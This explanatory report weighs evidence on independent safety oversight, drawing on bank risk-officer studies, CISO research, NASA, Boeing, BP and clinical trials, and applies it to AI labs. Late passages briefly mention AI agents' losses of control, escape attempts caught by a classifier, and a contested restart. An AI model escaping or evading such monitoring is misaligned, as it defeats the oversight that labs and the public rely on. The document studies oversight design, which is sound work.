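The researchers measured a bank's risk each year by the average fall in its shares on its worst 5% of trading days, which was typically 4.7%. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary amount, this average fall was about 13% smaller the following year, or roughly 4.1%. This result comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, so lasting differences in culture between banks can't explain it. When the researchers compared banks with one another instead, the reduction was only about 5%.

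The index doesn't include who the risk officer reports to, so the study is better evidence for giving the officer high rank and pay than for choosing a particular boss. The study also found that banks that suffered badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in later years, and didn't strengthen it any more than other banks did. Some banks may prefer risk, and so both take more of it and give their risk managers less power. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that changes in a bank's appetite for risk couldn't entirely explain their results, though they admitted that the effects of risk appetite and risk management are very hard to separate.

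### Studies that found no benefit, or harm

The sociologist Kim Pernell and two colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about much the same period after examining the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010. According to the University of Toronto, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset), but no more likely to use older and safer kinds.

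Pernell thinks risk managers had regained influence by promising to raise profits, and carried that goal into their new jobs. She also suggests that other managers became less careful once someone else was officially in charge of risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017) bases this second idea on moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to take risks afterwards. In a lab, researchers might similarly worry less about a sandbox because the company has a respected CISO.

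Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses tended to have stronger risk management the following year. Growth in derivatives trading may therefore have led some banks to appoint a chief risk officer, rather than the appointment causing the growth.

All these banks chose whether to have a chief risk officer. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a natural experiment by removing that choice for large listed banks. Those with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer, with deadlines in 2015. Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and three colleagues used data from 2005 to 2018 to compare the banks that had to change with banks that already complied. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it.

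*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports the results of 120 versions of an analysis, using five measures of bank risk. The new risk committees and officers were associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the versions and significantly higher risk in 14%. The other 83% showed no significant association. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction. The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), found no evidence that either the committee or the officer affected risk.

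This is the most convincing of the bank studies, because the law determined which banks had to act. But it covers only banks that waited until they had no choice, and some of them may have hired an officer with little power. A lab that wants an independent CISO could benefit more from one. The result is more discouraging for the EU's code of practice, which calls for an executive to monitor risk but can't easily make a reluctant company listen to that person.

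### Executives' expertise and data breaches

Researchers have studied the reporting lines of CISOs much less. Research does not appear to have firmly established that companies suffer fewer breaches when the CISO reports to someone outside IT. The published work is mostly about other executives and board committees, and its results conflict.

Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, examined companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US shares, from 2005 to 2013. Companies were more likely to report a breach if the chief executive had IT expertise or the board had a technology committee, which the researchers attributed to better detection. Companies were less likely to report one if the chief financial officer had IT expertise, which the researchers attributed to better prevention.

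Both interpretations are reasonable, but the data don't show which is right. Technically minded chief executives may run companies that are more attractive to hackers, and a financial officer who understands IT might be better at arguing that an incident doesn't need to be disclosed. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* covers 2005 to 2017 and finds that chief executives with IT expertise are associated with fewer breaches, the reverse of the earlier result. Because the results conflict, they are a poor basis for deciding how to organize a company.

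### Three ways to get the wrong answer

Some invented numbers show how easily such comparisons can mislead.

Suppose that 50 cautious companies each have a 4% chance of a serious incident per year, and 50 bold companies each have a 12% chance. Independent security chiefs don't affect these risks, but 40 of the cautious companies have one and only 10 of the bold companies do. The average risk is then 5.6% at companies with an independent chief and 10.4% at the others. This gap exists only because cautious companies are more likely to have an independent chief, but it makes independence appear to cut the risk almost in half.

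The opposite error occurs when companies appoint an independent security chief after a breach. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies without one, 200 have weak defences and a 30% yearly risk of a breach, while 800 have strong defences and a 2% risk. In the first year, 60 weak companies and 16 strong ones suffer a breach. All 76 then appoint an independent chief, which halves their risk. The next year, about 12% of those 76 companies suffer a breach, compared with about 6% of the rest, so the appointments appear to have doubled the risk even though they halved it.

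Lastly, a good security team notices a larger share of its breaches. If an ordinary team suffers ten breaches and notices half of them, it reports five. A better team might suffer only seven but notice 90% of them, and so report about six.

| What distorts the comparison | True effect of the independent chief or better team | With | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious companies choose independence | None | 5.6% have an incident | 10.4% have an incident |
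| Companies appoint a chief after a breach | Halves the risk | 12% have a breach | 6% have a breach |
| Better teams notice more | 30% fewer breaches | About 6 reported breaches | 5 reported breaches |

Researchers can deal with some of these problems. Following the same company over time, as Ellul and Yerramilli did, removes lasting differences in caution between companies, and a law like Dodd-Frank removes most of the company's choice. Detection is a serious problem for studies of reported breaches, but less so for the bank studies that used share prices, because a share price can fall whether or not the risk team noticed anything.

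### From banks to a handful of AI labs

There are too few frontier labs to repeat these studies on them. Suppose three of six labs have an independent CISO, and three of the six have a serious incident in a year. Even if all three incidents happen at the labs without an independent CISO, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

The bank results are also about a different job. A chief risk officer mainly measures and challenges risks that other people take, while a CISO also builds and runs defences. Banks have decades of data on loans and losses, but a lab's next model may be able to do things that no earlier model could. Regulators can step in if a bank ignores its chief risk officer, but a lab's CISO has no comparable authority to turn to. Share prices mostly reflect shareholders' losses, so they would be a poor measure of an incident that mainly harmed outsiders.

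We can therefore learn almost nothing about labs from the size of the effects, and we should not expect a CISO who reports to the board to add anything like 24 percentage points to a lab's value. The explanations for the effects probably apply better to labs, since they concern how people behave in organisations. Managers in a lab, too, could relax because somebody else is in charge of risk, and a lab could appoint an officer to satisfy a regulator and then ignore them.

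The same distortions would affect comparisons of AI labs, and may be worse there. A lab that counted only three losses of control over its agents, compared with OpenAI's 80 or more, might be much safer, or might have far fewer monitors. Anthropic's new classifier for escape attempts should increase the number of attempts the company records, even if its models behave as before. OpenAI centralised its incident response after July, so a simple comparison of labs would link centralised response with one of the worst incidents in the industry.

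Comparing a lab with itself over time would avoid some of these problems. Someone with access to OpenAI's records, for example, could check whether warnings reached senior leaders faster after each of its reorganisations in 2026. But the company's models, its monitoring and the public attention it received also changed during those months, and any of these changes could explain a difference in speed.

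## Accident inquiries and stop authority in other industries

Unlike share prices, accident inquiries can often show where a warning got lost between the person who noticed a danger and the person who could have acted on it, because investigators take testimony and read internal records. NASA is an especially useful case. After it lost the space shuttle Challenger, an inquiry told it to make its safety staff independent. When it lost Columbia 17 years later, a second inquiry found that it hadn't really done so.

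### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold weather, but their managers reversed the advice. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the officials who decided to launch did not know about the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing objections.

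Nobody invited the safety staff to the teleconference between Thiokol and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and none of them sat on the team that made key decisions during the countdown. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle's hardware. The headquarters official responsible for safety had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

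Reporting to a different boss would not have fixed everything, because some of the failures were the safety staff's own. Only one of the shuttle's first nine flights had an O-ring problem in those booster joints, but more than half of the next 16 did. Marshall's quality director told the Rogers Commission that his staff had this data but had never assembled it properly. In 1983, the safety director at another NASA centre proposed the change that ended a requirement to report flight safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers.

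The Commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator. The office would have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, enough staff, and no responsibility for running programmes.

### Columbia

NASA created the office within months but gave its head no direct authority over safety work at the centres, and that work still depended on the programmes for money. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return two weeks later, killing another crew of seven.

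This time safety staff were in the meetings, but they were "largely silent", according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The Board blamed this on their lack of resources independent of the shuttle programme. Programmes in effect bought safety services from the centres, so the safety staff's livelihoods depended on the managers they were checking. They also lacked the capacity for their own analysis, and had to argue against people who almost always knew more. One division chief held four overlapping roles at the centre, in the programme and for headquarters, and his duties included independently assessing his own activities.

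Engineers who suspected damage to Columbia's wing asked for pictures of it. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence they needed. The Board thought managers should instead have had to show that the shuttle was unharmed. OpenAI's 30-minute rule shifts the burden of proof in the same direction.

NASA tracked 4,222 components whose failure could destroy a shuttle and its crew, and the Board also found that it had granted waivers from its rules for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The Board therefore wanted an independent technical authority to set the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body that could waive them. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins" (reported by Warwick). The authority would also decide what counted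 as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

At an AI lab, this would mean that someone outside research decided how strong a sandbox had to be and approved every exception, which is a different job from advising on risk or vetoing a launch. Research leaders could still choose which models to train.

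The Board's models were the US Navy's submarine programmes and the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the Air Force. The Navy's reactor programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves at least eight years, and its leaders expect management to examine a decision harder when nobody dissents. Of the launches that the Aerospace Corporation verified, 2.9% failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. The Board credited the corporation's reviews with much of the difference, but military and commercial customers may also have differed in their rockets, budgets and tolerance for delay.

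### What NASA did next

NASA's first response followed the recommendation closely. Its chief engineer gave named experts authority over particular systems or disciplines. These experts drew on a headquarters fund and could not report to a programme manager. A separate engineering and safety centre, with a $45 million budget, received 49 requests in its first six months, at least two of them anonymous. An official at the centre said it could "stop a flight", according to Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004).

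A new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon moved the technical authority into the existing engineering departments, under the directors of NASA's centres. NASA's inspector general warned in *NASA’s Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* that an authority relying on those directors for its independence might not be what the Board had envisioned. Griffin (2013), in *The Role of Governance*, argued that his system kept the technical and programme chains of command apart until they met at the top. Without that separation, he wrote, either schedule and cost or technical perfection would always dominate.

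His example was the launch of the shuttle Discovery in July 2006. Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that the safety chief and the chief engineer both voted against it because foam might again break off, and that it was the first shuttle flight with a system NASA formally classed as an "unacceptable risk". Griffin overruled them (Spaceflight Now, *Shuttle launch date set despite safety objections*, 2006). Both men wrote on the launch certificate that they did not oppose his decision, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter on the space station (Harwood, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*).

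Discovery returned safely. The person in charge had received the objections in writing, with reasons, which had not happened before Challenger's launch. A lab could easily copy this procedure, and it would work even if the chief executive always had the final say.

NASA's later record is less encouraging. In June 2024, five thrusters failed as Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station. Investigators interviewed 66 people about the argument over how to bring the crew home. *We failed them* (The Space Review, 2026) reports that some interviewees felt NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One compared dissent to "pushing a rock uphill". Aerospace America (2026) reported that NASA had at times let its wish to have two companies able to carry crews override technical concerns.

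So more than 20 years after Columbia, at least some engineers thought the burden of proof had shifted back. Yet NASA made the cautious choice and sent Starliner home without its crew. NASA's outside safety panel thought that formally declaring a mishap or close call early on would have made it clearer who had authority over the crew's return. The panel's latest annual report, which NASA summarised in February 2026, named technical authority, staffing and budgets among the agency's biggest challenges. The panel wants technical authority to have adequate resources, lasting support from leaders, and independence from cost and schedule, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*.

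That panel is a warning that an independent body can still overlook a specific hazard. Congress created it after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, and it was independent of the shuttle programme. But its remit was so broad that the Rogers Commission found no sign that it had ever examined the booster joint.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to a unit of Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. These employees had a legal duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid and promoted them.

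In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX found that at least four of the FAA's representatives inside Boeing knew of the test and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

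Congress responded with a law that set civil penalties for interfering with these employees and gave the FAA a say in who joins the unit. Boeing also changed who managed them. An expert panel, ordered by Congress, examined the results in February 2024. It found that the new structure reduced opportunities for retaliation but did not eliminate them, because managers could still affect the engineers' salaries and furlough ranking. It also found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Its 53 recommendations included stronger protection for the unit's independence.

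In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the company unit that certifies aircraft on the FAA's behalf to approve a 737 MAX on schedule, though the member thought it did not meet the standards. The member had apparently resisted, as the unit's members are supposed to. That same month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some final safety certificates for new aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA can take back the authority it delegates to Boeing, but no outside body has a similar remedy over an AI lab's internal reviewers.

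### Texas City

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured about 180 in March 2005. Workers restarting a unit after maintenance had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The site's safety staff were part of the refinery's organization, and the refinery's managers had wide discretion over how to run it.

The BP refinery's own safety plan for 2005 warned that someone was likely to be killed there within 12 to 18 months, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report. BP's rules called for a formal safety review before a restart, which should have kept nonessential people away. Nobody carried it out, because the coordinator responsible did not realise it applied. Many of the dead were in or near temporary trailers close to the unit.

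A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker examined all five of BP's US refineries. It found that BP had treated low rates of injury from accidents such as falls as evidence that its plants were safe from explosions. Audits often checked legal compliance rather than how well the protections worked, and the same faults recurred. The panel recommended clear accountability from the chief executive down, better measures of explosion risk, and an independent monitor who would report to BP's board for at least five years. It did not find enough evidence to say whether BP had deliberately withheld safety spending to cut costs.

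An AI lab could make the same measurement error if it took a low count of data thefts or stolen passwords as evidence that its models can't escape.

### Who stops a clinical trial

Medicine has a routine way to stop valuable research. In a large trial, chance determines which patients receive a new drug and which receive a placebo or an older treatment. In a typical blinded trial, neither the patients nor the investigators treating them know who is in which group, but a data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and statisticians from outside the trial, is allowed to see this information.

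An independent statistician compares deaths and other outcomes between the groups and gives the results to the committee in a closed session. The committee then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The sponsor, such as a drug company, usually makes the decision. It can reject the recommendation, but it would have to defend itself to regulators and ethics boards if patients came to harm.

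| | Clinical trial | AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees results while the work continues | The committee and its statistician | Researchers, and whoever receives the alerts |
| Who recommends a stop | The committee | Usually safety or security staff |
| Who decides | The sponsor | The staff on call, or the chief executive |
| When they set the threshold | Before the trial | Sometimes before the run |

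Committees set thresholds in advance because checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. If a committee checks a useless drug five times and stops whenever the result would pass the usual 5% test, it has about a 14% chance of wrongly declaring success. The O'Brien–Fleming rule, a common solution, requires much stronger evidence at early checks. With five equally spaced checks, the difference between the treatment and control groups must be 4.56 standard errors at the first check and 2.04 at the last. Committees often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

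The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed the value of separating the people who monitor a trial's results from the people who run it. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, believing that the drugs saved lives. In 1989 the monitoring board saw that 56 of 730 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, and that part of the trial stopped. Investigators who were sure that the drugs worked would have found those numbers much harder to accept if they had been monitoring the results themselves.

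Monitoring committees can also misjudge. In late 1999, the safety panel for a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx saw roughly twice as many serious heart problems and deaths among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking another painkiller. The panel let the trial, which was about stomach damage, continue. The other drug might have protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a later trial confirmed the risk.

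Sponsors usually pay committee members, so the members' independence comes largely from having careers elsewhere, which a CISO doesn't have. A lab could use a similar committee to decide whether to hold a planned run or approve a restart, and could agree in advance on the evidence to use. The lab couldn't blind its researchers as a trial does, because they would still have to see how their model was behaving. A committee that meets every few months also couldn't handle an urgent decision in the middle of the night.

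### Letting anyone stop the work

Many factories, construction sites and oil companies give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that looks dangerous. US rules have required it on offshore oil and gas facilities since 2013. Under those rules, anyone told to stop must do so at once. Work resumes only when a designated person on the facility decides that the danger is over, and that person must put the decision in writing.

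How often people use the authority varies widely. At Toyota's plant in Kentucky, a worker pulled the cord about a dozen times per shift, and typically one of those pulls stopped the line, according to a 1992 Harvard Business School case study by Kazuhiro Mishina. Pulling the cord calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the leader hasn't cleared the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work station.

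Workers elsewhere are more reluctant to speak up. In a survey of more than 2,600 employees, mostly in oil and gas, the consultancy RAD Group found that people said they spoke up about only two in five of the unsafe acts they saw. Some said they stayed silent because the other person would get angry or because speaking up would make no difference. People probably overstate how often they speak up, so the true share may be lower. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", but the Board found that managers sometimes disregarded such time-outs.

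Mistakes are also more expensive at a lab. A needless pull of the cord at Toyota wastes a few minutes at most, while the engineer's decision in the 2 a.m. example cost the lab $400,000. OpenAI's rule resembles Toyota's in that an alert brings help first and a stop follows by default. But Toyota's workers practise every day, whereas severe alerts at a lab should be rare. Regular drills, or a count of how often staff stop smaller jobs, would show whether people feel free to use the power, and the board should worry if that count is zero over a year.

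### Reading accidents backwards

In each of these disasters, somebody inside the organisation had important evidence beforehand. The people responsible for checking safety depended on the operation for money, information or career prospects. Those who wanted to continue rarely had to prove that continuing was safe. Formal independence did little when the checkers lacked staff, as at NASA headquarters in 1986, or their own analysis, as in 2003.

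But inquiries examine failures, so they can make a common arrangement look like a cause. Suppose that safety staff report to the managers they check at 80 of 100 companies, and that this makes no difference to each company's 5% risk of a major accident. On average, five companies would have accidents, and investigators would find that reporting line at four of them. Most CISOs at ordinary companies report to an IT executive, so an inquiry into almost any breach is likely to find that the CISO did.

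After an accident, it is also easy to pick out the warning that proved right from the many that came to nothing. If Discovery had broken up in 2006, investigators would surely have described two senior officials' "no-go" votes as the warning that Griffin ignored. But its safe return doesn't show that he was right to launch. Even if the risk wasn't worth taking, a flight with a 2% chance of disaster would go well 98 times in 100.

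An inquiry's interpretation of an accident can also become fixed. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that journalists and academics writing about Challenger have relied on the Rogers Commission's evidence and mainly added analysis that confirms its account of bad communication. People with the same access can also disagree. Spaceflight Now reported that seven members of the group that reviewed NASA's return to flight after Columbia filed nearly 20 pages of their own observations, while colleagues, some with more experience running large organisations, reached different conclusions.

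The inquiries are therefore better evidence of how a check fails than of how often it does. The details of NASA's funding show how a programme could weaken its own overseers, which the bank studies could not have revealed. Whether the same thing happens at AI labs is partly guesswork. A launch is decided at one moment and draws on a century of engineering, while a training run lasts for weeks and may produce abilities nobody has seen before. Stopping a run is also much safer than interrupting a flight or a refinery start-up, which makes it easier for a lab to be cautious than for NASA or BP.

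AI labs have also had far less outside scrutiny. The Columbia board investigated for seven months and published its findings on NASA's budgets, managers and internal messages. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI was much narrower and did not cover the managers. If California's lawsuit goes ahead, the state's lawyers may be the first outsiders who can compel OpenAI to show who approved the restart on 7 July.
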